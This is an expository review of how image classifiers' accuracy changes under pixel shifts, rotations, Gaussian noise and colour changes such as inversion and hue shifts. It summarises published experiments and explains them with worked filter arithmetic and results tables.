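When pooling subsamples by a factor of two, shifting its input by two places moves the output by exactly one place. Repeated subsampling multiplies the shift needed to move the final output by a whole place. In the CNN InceptionResNetV2 the total factor is 60, so Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, expect exact invariance for only one in 60², or 3,600, of the possible shifts.

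Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how often a one-pixel shift changes the label a network predicts. In one test they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it for the network and then moved the square diagonally by a pixel. This changed 6% to 7% of the labels for three standard CNNs. In a harsher test they shrank each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed 18% to 20% of the labels. A ResNet-50 from a different software library did worse, with 14% of its labels changing in the first test and 29% in the second. People could not see the difference between the original and shifted images.

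A one-pixel shift almost never changed the networks' labels for photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the labels for nearly 30% of those that resembled them least, even in the milder cropping test. Azulay and Weiss conclude that the networks learn to tolerate shifts only for images like those they were trained on. This helps to explain why shifts do so little harm in benchmarks, where the test photographs have the same typical framing as the training photographs. In ImageNet, for instance, nearly all the Tibetan terriers appear in centred close-ups of the face.

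Zhang's remedy, known in signal processing as anti-aliasing, is to blur the values before discarding any, which brings the two outputs in the table closer together. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, and the share of images that got the same label after being shifted two different ways by up to 2.1 points. But when Azulay and Weiss tested anti-aliased networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels.

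Later layers can undo the benefit of blurring. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright pixel becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and subsampling, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if it starts one place over. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step discards everything below 5, the first row produces no response and the second still does.

Newer designs handle wrap-around shifts better. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses the feature values to choose which positions to keep, so the choice moves with the image. When Michaeli and Soudry added this method to XCiT-Small, whole-pixel shifts changed no labels, but half-pixel shifts still changed 6%. With their own redesign, both kinds of shift changed about 0.5% of labels, and accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the original model.

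When a real camera turns slightly, a column of pixels disappears on one side and a new one appears on the other, so the picture doesn't wrap around. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving the crop window within a larger photograph. A random one-pixel move changed 5.5% of ResNet-50's predicted labels, close to what Azulay and Weiss had found, and 2.4% of DINOv2's. It changed 1% of the labels predicted by a CNN built to be exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts.

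DINOv2's features were less stable than its labels. Shifman and Weiss used the features to find the most similar picture to each photograph among 1,300 others of the same class. For 38% of photographs, at least one of the allowed one-pixel moves changed the match.

### How average and worst-case accuracy diverge

For a given number of mistakes, worst-case accuracy falls further below the average when the mistakes are spread across more photographs. Suppose a network correctly labels four upright photographs, and a tester rotates each one to four other angles.

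| Photograph | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| C | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | right | right | right | right |

Seventeen of the 20 answers are right, an average accuracy of 85%. But only photograph A is classified correctly at every angle, so worst-case accuracy is 25%. If all three mistakes had been on photograph D, the average would still be 85%, but worst-case accuracy would be 75%.

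In real networks, mistakes are spread widely across rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues combined the 31 angles of their rotation test with 25 shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size, for 775 versions of each image. The angles at which a network failed did not form one continuous range, so an image might be labelled correctly at 5 and 15 degrees but not at 10. Trying just ten random combinations per image cut worst-case accuracy to 47.8% on ImageNet and 20.1% on CIFAR-10. Testing all 775 cut it much further, as the rows for standard training show.

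| Data and training | Unaltered: accuracy, % | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |

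Even the average losses are larger than Maheshwari's. This ResNet-50 lost eight points from random rotation alone, while interpolating between the angles Maheshwari tested gives a loss of about four for random tilts of up to 30 degrees. The two tests used different copies of the network and may have cropped the photographs differently.

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images almost removed the average drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and greatly improved the worst case. On ImageNet it barely helped in the worst case, and accuracy on upright photographs fell by ten points. The benefit also depended on how the gaps left at the edges of a rotated or shifted image were filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black gaps had a worst-case accuracy of 60% when tested with black gaps and 41% when the gaps were filled by mirroring the image.

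Engstrom and colleagues got better results by trying ten random transformations of each training image and training on the one with the largest error. This made training about six times slower. They also tested a method that needs no retraining, in which the network labels several randomly transformed copies of an image and the most common label is used. For the standard ImageNet network, this voting raised worst-case accuracy from 31% to 40% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by almost three percentage points. Combining voting with worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy to 56%.

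### Does tolerance of rotation cost robustness to pixel changes?

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that a network loses some robustness to small pixel changes as it becomes more tolerant of rotation. Their tests use worst-case (adversarial) changes, with a limit on how much any pixel value may change.

CNNs trained with larger random rotations were less robust to adversarial pixel changes. The effect was strongest on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained with rotations of up to 60 degrees kept its robustness above 80% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the full range. One trained with rotations of up to 180 degrees lost more than half its robustness at a limit of only 0.1. Digits are an awkward test of such large rotations, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Conversely, networks trained to resist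 larger adversarial changes gave fewer images the same label after rotation, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Kamath and colleagues also prove that the conflict is unavoidable for one artificial kind of data. Each "image" has a single value that indicates the right class with probability p, plus many pairs of values that each carry weak evidence. Together the pairs identify the class more than 99% of the time. Swapping the two values in every pair, which stands in for a half turn, reverses that evidence, and so does a small adversarial change to each value. A classifier that relies on the pairs fails under both alterations. One that relies on the single value is right with probability p, and no classifier can do better than that under both.

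Real photographs may not be built like this, and the results of Engstrom and colleagues suggest a weaker conflict. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against adversarial pixel changes was 21.0% accurate under worst-case rotation, compared with 24.7% for the standard network. But it was also less accurate on upright images, at 80.2% compared with 92.6%, so the two networks kept similar shares of their original accuracy, about 26% and 27%. Neither paper tests whether training with rotations makes a network more vulnerable to random noise.

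## Why does noise do so much damage inside a network?

A filter in the first layer of a network can shrink the noise in the pixels or enlarge it, depending on the filter's weights.

### What a filter does to noise

Let a filter have weights wᵢ, and let each pixel value xᵢ carry an independent noise value zᵢ. The filter's output is then

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + zᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢzᵢ.

The term Σ wᵢxᵢ is the output for the clean image, and Σ wᵢzᵢ is the noise. The variances of independent numbers add, and multiplying a number by w multiplies its variance by w², so

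output noise variance = σ² Σ wᵢ².

Two small filters give very different results for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The Sobel filter is a standard detector of vertical edges.

| Filter | Weights, row by row | Sum of squared weights | Output noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | −1, 0, 1; −2, 0, 2; −1, 0, 1 | 12 | 0.1 × √12 ≈ 0.35 |
| Averaging | 1/9 in all nine places | 1/9 | 0.1 × √(1/9) ≈ 0.03 |

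Noise of 0.35 matters more for faint edges than for strong ones. A vertical edge where the brightness jumps by h gives a Sobel output of 4h. A jump of 180 brightness levels out of 255, which might be the outline of an object, gives about 2.8, eight times the noise. A jump of 30 levels gives 0.47, not much more than the noise, and a jump of 10 levels, which might be fur, gives 0.16, less than half the noise. The averaging filter removes two thirds of the noise, but it also blurs the fur.

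A brightness change that adds v to every pixel changes a filter's output by v times the sum of its weights. The Sobel filter's weights sum to zero, so its output doesn't change as long as no pixel value is clipped.

Noise that averages out to zero in the pixels can also become a false signal deeper in the network. Most CNNs follow a filter with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero. In an evenly coloured area, the clean Sobel output is zero. Noise makes about half of the outputs positive and half negative, and ReLU keeps only the positive ones, so the average output rises from zero to 0.35/√(2π), or about 0.14. An edge of about nine brightness levels would give the same output, so the noise resembles faint edges throughout the area.

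### Patch size, resolution and model size

If the first layer matters this much, networks with different first layers should differ in noise tolerance. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 trained models from the public library timm on ImageNet photographs with and without Gaussian noise of sigma 0.2 to 0.44. They ranked the models by accuracy on each version and treated a rise in rank under noise as a sign of robustness. They report that four design patterns go with robustness: larger filters in the first layer, lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and ordinary supervised training of ViTs instead of CLIP's training on images with captions.

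The first layer of a ViT computes weighted sums over whole patches, so the patch size is the filter size. The ViTs below were all pretrained on the same large image collection with the same recipe, then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Model size | Patch width, pixels | Image width, pixels | Clean accuracy, % | Noisy accuracy, % | Drop in points | Places gained under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
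| Tiny | 16 | 224 | 75.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 | 111 |
| Small | 16 | 224 | 81.4 | 62.4 | 19.0 | 165 |
| Base | 8 | 224 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 27 |
| Base | 16 | 224 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 65 |
| Base | 32 | 224 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | 327 |
| Base | 16 | 384 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 15.1 | −79 |
| Large | 16 | 224 | 85.8 | 76.6 | 9.2 | 86 |

Gains in rank are a misleading way to compare patch sizes. The Base model with 32-pixel patches gained 327 places, yet it lost more accuracy than the models with smaller patches. It started in 719th place, so it had far more places to gain than the model with 8-pixel patches, which started in 145th. In some other families, the models with 32-pixel patches lost slightly less accuracy than those with 16-pixel patches but were still less accurate under noise.

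The finding on resolution is better supported. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues includes 12 pairs of ViTs that differ in input resolution but share a design and training recipe. The higher-resolution model lost more accuracy in every pair, by 0.2 to 12.8 percentage points.

Model size made the biggest difference in this table in percentage points, with a drop of 35 points for the Tiny model and 9 for the Large one. Kim and colleagues considered patch size and resolution much more important, which is true when the comparison uses changes in rank.

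Comparisons of ready-made models can only show correlations, so Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five smaller image datasets of pets, birds, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. Larger first-layer filters and smaller images each improved accuracy under noise.

They also prove a scaling rule for low-pass filters, which let gradual changes in brightness through and suppress rapid ones. If a filter is k pixels wide, the noise energy (variance) in its output is at most a constant divided by k². For an averaging filter it is exactly σ²/k², where σ² is the variance of the input noise, so doubling the width quarters the noise energy and halves the standard deviation. Shrinking a noisy picture has a similar effect if the software smooths it first. Shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels per side leaves (224/384)², or about 34%, of the noise energy in each pixel.

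The proof assumes the filter is low-pass. Kim and colleagues check this assumption on averaging and Gaussian filters, but a trained first layer also contains edge filters, which, like the Sobel filter, are not low-pass. The theorem also covers only the noise, not the image detail that a large filter removes.

### Average and max pooling

Pooling replaces a small window of values with a single number, such as their mean or maximum. Suppose a 2 × 2 window contains four equal values, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Their mean is unbiased and has a mean squared error of σ²/4. Their maximum is too high by about 1.03σ on average, because it is whichever value the noise raised most. Its mean squared error is 1.55σ², about six times that of the mean. With a 3 × 3 window, the maximum is too high by about 1.49σ on average, and its mean squared error is about 23 times that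 of the mean.

The bias disappears when one value exceeds the others by much more than the noise, because the maximum then almost always comes from the same position. The maximum's mean squared error is then σ². Averaging still reduces the noise, but it also dilutes the strong value.

Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the first pooling layer in ResNet-50-D, a variant of ResNet-50, and retraining the model. In these tests, sigma ranged from 0.1 to 0.22.

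| Images | Clean accuracy, %: max | Clean: average | Noisy accuracy, %: max | Noisy: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 | 53.6 |
| Everyday objects | 80.5 | 81.6 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| Aircraft | 68.8 | 69.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Birds | 67.3 | 65.9 | 26.0 | 31.1 |
| Cars | 84.8 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 |

Average pooling improved accuracy on noisy images in all five collections, although the gain on cars was smaller than the variation between training runs. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than two points. This comparison is better causal evidence than the rankings because only the pooling differed. The theorem doesn't quite fit a real ResNet, because pooling there follows overlapping filters, so the noise in neighbouring values is not independent.

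Using average pooling in all the later layers that reduce resolution helped only slightly more than changing the first pooling layer. Even with average pooling, the networks lost 20 to 35 points to noise, so max pooling causes only a small part of the damage.

### Why CLIP models lose more

Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another. The supervised ViTs tested by Kim and colleagues use a divisor of 0.5, while CLIP models use divisors between 0.26 and 0.28. Noise with a sigma of 0.1 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 when it enters a supervised ViT and about 0.38 when it enters a CLIP model.

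Kim and colleagues state this as a theorem. If a network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, then it changes by at most L/s times the change in the original pixels, where s is the smallest divisor. If L is the same for both kinds of model, the second limit is 0.5/0.261, or 1.91, times as high for CLIP.

This explanation is weak because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the picture as much as the noise, so the ratio between them stays the same. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, and L may differ between the two kinds of model because it depends on the trained weights.

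The experiments by Kim and colleagues are more convincing. They fine-tuned six CLIP models to recognise pet breeds, once with CLIP's constants and once with the supervised models' constants. The supervised constants raised accuracy on noisy images by 6.5 to 21.6 points. The largest gain was from 54.0% to 75.6%, in a model whose accuracy on clean images rose by only about two points. Two supervised ViTs gained a point or less from the same constants. The constants clearly matter for CLIP models, but they don't explain the whole gap, since the CLIP models still reached only 76% to 87% under noise, compared with 89% and 93% for the supervised ones.

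Kim and colleagues compare eight versions of the same ViT, four supervised and four based on CLIP. Noise lowered ImageNet accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, on average 15.4 percentage points for the supervised versions and 16.5 for the CLIP versions, and the two ranges overlapped.

### Noise and spatial frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry much of the fine detail.

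The strength of each wave is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. So by the rule for filters, independent noise adds the same variance, σ², at every frequency. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise that is small compared with a photograph's low-frequency waves can be larger than its high-frequency ones.

A left-right flip only mirrors the waves, and a small tilt turns them while leaving their strengths almost unchanged. But a quarter turn also preserves their strengths, and it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 26 points. Frequency can help explain the damage from noise, but it cannot explain on its own why networks tolerate some geometric transformations and not others.

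Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested whether networks use high frequencies. They trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs with part of the frequency range removed. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies left, when the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with only high frequencies left, even though the remaining detail was almost invisible to people. Fine detail is therefore useful for classifying clean photographs, and ordinary training does not penalise a network for relying on it.

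They also added one wave at a time to the test photographs, always with the same total strength. A standard ResNet-50 was very sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The wave changed pixel values by about 0.07 on average (RMS), and at some frequencies accuracy fell below 30%. Maheshwari's ResNet-50 was still 68% accurate under a larger change, Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.1. A single repeated pattern can evidently do more harm than the same amount of energy spread over all frequencies.

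Yin and colleagues tested this more directly by training ResNet-50s with filters that removed either high or low frequencies from the image before it entered the network. They trained another ResNet-50 on photographs with added Gaussian noise of sigma up to 0.4. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with results for the altered photographs averaged over the five severities.

| Test photographs | Standard | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed | Trained on noise |
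|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 69.6 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 35.8 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 47.4 |

Contrast changes and artificial fog mainly affect low frequencies. Removing high frequencies made the network better on noise but worse on contrast and fog, and removing low frequencies did the opposite. Like removing high frequencies, training on noise improved results on noise, by 25 points, but lowered them by 9 on contrast and 10 on fog. Yin and colleagues conclude that training on noise shifts the network towards low-frequency information.

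The results also show that this account is incomplete. Removing high frequencies, which carry fine detail, reduced the accuracy drop caused by noise from 31 points to 22, so much of the damage remained. Changes confined to low frequencies can also be harmful, since changes in contrast lowered the standard network's accuracy by 32 points.

Yin and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise whose strength at each frequency matched the fog's. In the thickest fog, the network's accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for a standard network. If frequency content were all that mattered, the training should have improved accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of a natural image.

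Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

The standard network's 44.9% under noise is also much higher than the 29% implied by Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores for ResNet-50. One reason may be that Yin and colleagues tested the noisy images directly, while Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as JPEG files, and this compression slightly alters the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of compression on Inception v3, a CNN. Compression lowered the standard version's accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 36.6%, and that of a version trained on noise from 67.5% to 40.3%. It therefore removed most of the benefit of training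 on noise, although people can hardly see the change in the images.

### Shifted activations

Many CNNs contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each filter's outputs on a standard scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In normal use, both numbers come from the training images, so they are wrong for noisy images.

Suppose a Sobel-like filter's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to those outputs raises the total to √(0.5² + 0.35²), or about 0.61. The layer still divides by 0.5, so its outputs have a standard deviation of 1.22 instead of 1. ReLU then turns part of this extra spread into a higher mean, as in the earlier example, so the next layer's inputs have the wrong mean and the wrong spread.

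Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured these shifts in a ResNet-50. If a feature has mean μ and standard deviation s on clean images, and μ′ and s′ on altered ones, its shift is given by

shift² = ((μ′ − μ)/s)² + (s′/s − 1)².

In the example above, the mean is unchanged and the shift is 0.22. Across the corruptions in ImageNet-C, larger shifts correlated with higher error rates, especially within a single category, such as the types of noise.

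To test whether the shifts cause the errors rather than just accompany them, Schneider and colleagues corrected the shifts by recalculating the means and standard deviations from the altered photographs. They used no labels and left the network's weights unchanged. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all 15 corruption types, rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. It reached 48.6% when they used only eight altered photographs at a time, combined with the old training statistics. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports that the same correction improves robustness.

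The new means and standard deviations could not have helped unless the network was still extracting useful information from the altered photographs. In Schneider and colleagues' results, ResNet-50 is 76.1% accurate on clean photographs, so the correction recovered 11.5 of the 37 points lost, or about 31%. They argue that the shifts explain most of the lost accuracy, but these figures suggest a smaller share. The 31% is an average over blur, weather and other corruptions as well as noise, and the share for noise alone could be different.

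The correction cannot recover everything because it does not remove the noise. In the Sobel-like filter example, dividing by 0.61 restores the standard deviation to 1, but about a third of the variance is still noise.

The method also needs a batch of images altered in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images before ImageNet gained almost nothing from the method, and a larger one became slightly worse. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so much data had already removed much of the shift.

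Networks without batch normalisation are also vulnerable, so batch normalisation is not the cause of the problem. ResNet-50s using either of two alternatives did slightly better on corrupted images than the standard network, but worse than the standard network with corrected statistics.

### From noise to the nearest mistake

Noise lowers accuracy when it pushes images across the boundary between one label and another. Ford and colleagues use this to link errors under random noise to worst-case errors.

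Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. This part is a weighted sum of the noise values, with squared weights that add up to 1, so by the rule for filters its standard deviation is σ, however many pixels the image has. The share of noisy copies that end up on the wrong side is therefore

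error rate = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For an error rate of 1%, d/σ must be 2.33. At sigma 0.1, the boundary is then only 0.23 from the clean image.

The noise added to a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has a typical length of 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the boundary. Almost all of this length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label.

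Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the sigma that gave a 1% error rate, then used an automated search to find the nearest mistake. For most images, the distance to that mistake was close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one example, at sigma 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle mistake at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But the search also found a mistake with the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the error rate for a single label is a poor guide to the distance of the nearest mistake of any kind.

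A related theorem holds for boundaries of any shape. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of all the noisy copies must lie within 2.33σ of a mistake. For higher error rates below one half, that distance is smaller. The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, whereas the flat-boundary formula gives the distance from the clean image and is only approximate for real networks.

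If both kinds of error reflect the distance to the boundary, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that training against worst-case changes also improved accuracy under noise, and that training on noise gave some protection against small worst-case changes. The exception was an MNIST network that resisted small worst-case changes but was no better under noise. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

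Distance to the nearest boundary is a poor guide to how a network handles flips. A left-right flip typically moves a photograph further than noise at sigma 0.1 does, but to a place where the network rarely gives a different label.

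## Which colour changes are harmless and which are not?

A colour change can barely affect a network's accuracy or remove most of it. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) altered the colours of 49,101 ImageNet test photographs in 15 ways. A ResNet, probably ResNet-152 judging by its accuracy of 78.3% on the unaltered photographs, lost 1.8 percentage points when they reduced each photograph to 64 colours and 60 points when they kept only the blue channel.

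The table below combines their results with those of other studies. The white-balance figure comes from Afifi and Brown (2019), *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*. The figure for inverted traffic signs comes from Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*. The results for random colour shifts and the other inversions come from *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The brightness results come from Yin and colleagues and the saturation results from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and both are averaged over five severities.

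| Colour change | Network | Images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in colour but not lightness | ResNet | ImageNet | 1.5 |
| Reduction to 64 colours | ResNet | ImageNet | 1.8 |
| Brightness | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 6.4 |
| Restriction to the colours of newspaper print | ResNet | ImageNet | 6.7 |
| Every hue set to red | ResNet | ImageNet | 10.7 |
| Greyscale | ResNet | ImageNet | 10.9 |
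| Wrong white balance | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 11.1 |
| Random shift of hue and saturation | VGG | CIFAR-10 | 21 |
| Saturation | AlexNet | ImageNet | 22 |
| Inversion | ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 41 |
| Inversion | VGG | CIFAR-10 | 50 |
| Blue channel only | ResNet | ImageNet | 60 |
| Inversion | VGG | Traffic signs | 86 |

The order is only rough, because the networks and images differ. AlexNet lost 24 points in greyscale, so differences between the networks, not the colour changes, explain why changing the saturation seems to do twice as much harm as removing it completely. For comparison, interpolating between Maheshwari's settings suggests that ResNet-152 would lose 11 points under noise with a sigma of about 0.15.

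Cameras adjust white balance so that white objects look white under any light, and a wrong setting leaves an orange or blue cast. Afifi and Brown simulated five settings in two camera styles, producing ten versions of each photograph. Six CNNs, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, lost an average of 10.2 to 11.2 points of accuracy on these versions. A strong cast probably lowers accuracy by more than this, because one of the five settings usually looks much like the correct one. If that setting did no harm, ResNet-50's average loss under the other four would be about 14 points.

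A wrong colour cast can do about as much damage as removing colour entirely. GoogLeNet lost 10.7 points in Afifi and Brown's colour-cast test and 10.9 in De and Pedersen's greyscale test.

### Offset, gain and inversion

Part of this ordering follows from the arithmetic of an edge filter. Suppose a filter's weights wᵢ add up to zero, as the Sobel filter's do, and its output for pixel values xᵢ between 0 and 1 is r = Σ wᵢxᵢ. For an inverted image, the output is

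Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢxᵢ = −r.

The last column below gives the Sobel filter's output at an edge where brightness rises by 180 of the 255 levels.

| Change | New pixel value | Filter output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | r | 2.8 |
| Offset (brighter by v) | x + v | r | 2.8 |
| Gain (all values halved) | x/2 | r/2 | 1.4 |
| Inversion | 1 − x | −r | −2.8 |

A uniform offset doesn't change the filter's output, and a gain scales it. Inversion keeps the outline in place but reverses the output's sign, so a dark-to-light edge produces the output of a light-to-dark edge. ReLU then replaces the −2.8 with zero, and a filter with the opposite weights, if the network has one, responds instead. But the next layer's weights stay the same, so weights that match a dark pupil in a light eye don't match the inverted eye.

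This suggests that colour changes should do little harm if they preserve the direction of edges and a lot if they reverse it.

Solarisation keeps some differences between pixel values and shrinks or reverses others. With a threshold of 128, the values 10, 20, 200, 230 become 10, 20, 55, 25. The first difference stays at +10, the second shrinks from +180 to +35, and the third changes from +30 to −30. Solarisation also destroys information, because 20 and 235 both become 20. By the rule, it should be harmful.

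Swapping colour channels is closely related to shifting the hue. A hue shift of a third of the colour wheel moves each pixel's red value to green, its green value to blue and its blue value to red. This doesn't change the output of a filter with the same weights in all three channels, since it only adds the channels together, but it does change the output of a filter that responds to red next to green. Channel swaps should therefore do about as much harm as large hue shifts. None of the studies in the table tested this prediction or the one about solarisation.

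### Negative images

Hosseini and colleagues trained CNNs on ordinary images and tested them on inverted ones, which look like photographic negatives. They used CIFAR-10, the MNIST digits and a dataset covering 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They also asked ten people to identify the signs, using a chart with an example of each.

| Images | Viewer | Ordinary: accuracy, % | Inverted: accuracy, % |
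|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer CNN | 78.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine-layer CNN | 84.0 | 47.9 |
| Digits | CNN | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| Traffic signs, colour | CNN | 98.5 | 12.7 |
| Traffic signs, grey | CNN | 98.1 | 12.3 |
| Traffic signs, colour | People | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Traffic signs, grey | People | 98.0 | 96.4 |

Inverting the grey signs cannot change any hues, yet the network lost as much accuracy on them as on the colour signs. Reversing light and dark is therefore enough to cause nearly all the damage. People's accuracy fell by less than two points, so the inverted signs were still easy to read.

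Hosseini and colleagues attribute the smaller drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10 to variety in the training images. CIFAR-10's birds come in many colours, whereas stop signs all share the same colours. Deeper networks also did better on inverted CIFAR-10 images. But adding shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training set lowered accuracy on inverted digits from 34.7% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

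*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* provides a more direct test of the edge explanation. It replaces a network's first layer with units whose output is

Σ_c α_c |Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)xᵢ,c| + b,

where c runs over the three colour channels, w̄ is the average weight, α_c is a positive weight for each channel and b is a constant. Subtracting w̄ makes the weights add up to zero, so a uniform offset has no effect. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so inversion has no effect either.

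The paper tested these edge units with and without random colour shifts in training. Tiny ImageNet contains 64-pixel-wide photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and network | Ordinary: accuracy, % | Inverted | Random colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10, edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on colour shifts | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
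| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 52.4 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, edge units | 44.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, trained on colour shifts | 48.6 | 19.7 | 46.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, both | 42.3 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

On CIFAR-10, colour inversion lowered accuracy by 50 points without edge units and by about one point with them. The units also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by five points on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, so absolute colour and brightness help models classify images.

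However, the experiment introduces zero-sum weights and an absolute value at the same time. Many ordinary first-layer filters have weights that do not add up to zero, and they respond to particular colours as well as to edges. For example, one filter in the paper's standard network responds to deep orange above light blue. Inversion does more than reverse the sign of such filters' output. A network with zero-sum weights but no absolute value would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

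The paper also reports that networks whose responses to edges of random colours varied less lost less accuracy under inversion, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 between that variability and robustness. This adds little evidence because only four kinds of network were tested on each dataset, and the correlations mostly reflect whether a network had edge units.

A left-right flip reverses vertical edges too, yet it barely affects ResNet-50's accuracy, so reversed edges cannot fully explain the harm from colour inversion. A flip leaves horizontal edges alone and keeps a dark object darker than its background, whereas inversion changes both. Standard ImageNet training also includes mirror images but not negatives.

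### Random and searched shifts

A hue shift does much more damage when it is chosen to fool the network than when it is random. In Hosseini and Poovendran's CIFAR-10 test, described earlier, one random hue shift fooled the network on about 14% of images, while searching for shifts that fooled it cut its accuracy to 5.7%.

The search first changes only the hue, by a random amount. Each later try combines a new random hue shift with a random saturation shift from a range that widens slowly, and the search stops as soon as the network gives a different label. If every try had an independent 14% chance of changing the label, 19 tries would bring accuracy below 5.7%. Real tries on the same image are not independent, since some images keep their label under nearly every shift. But a network that loses only a modest amount of accuracy on average can still fail almost completely under a search.

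Training a CNN to resist small worst-case pixel changes did not help, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4% under the same search. Training on random colour shifts helped considerably, with accuracy falling only from 89.9% to 69.1%.

Some of this damage was to image features other than colour. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that large saturation shifts push many pixel values to the end of their scale (clipping), which can erase important features and exaggerate minor ones. The paper's tests used random saturation shifts small enough to avoid this, but the standard networks still lost 21 points on both datasets. Random colour shifts can therefore do considerable harm even without clipping.

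Edge units reduced that loss to four points on CIFAR-10 but only to about ten on Tiny ImageNet. A hue shift changes the three channels by different amounts, so it can weaken an edge in one channel and strengthen it in another, and discarding the sign does not undo this.

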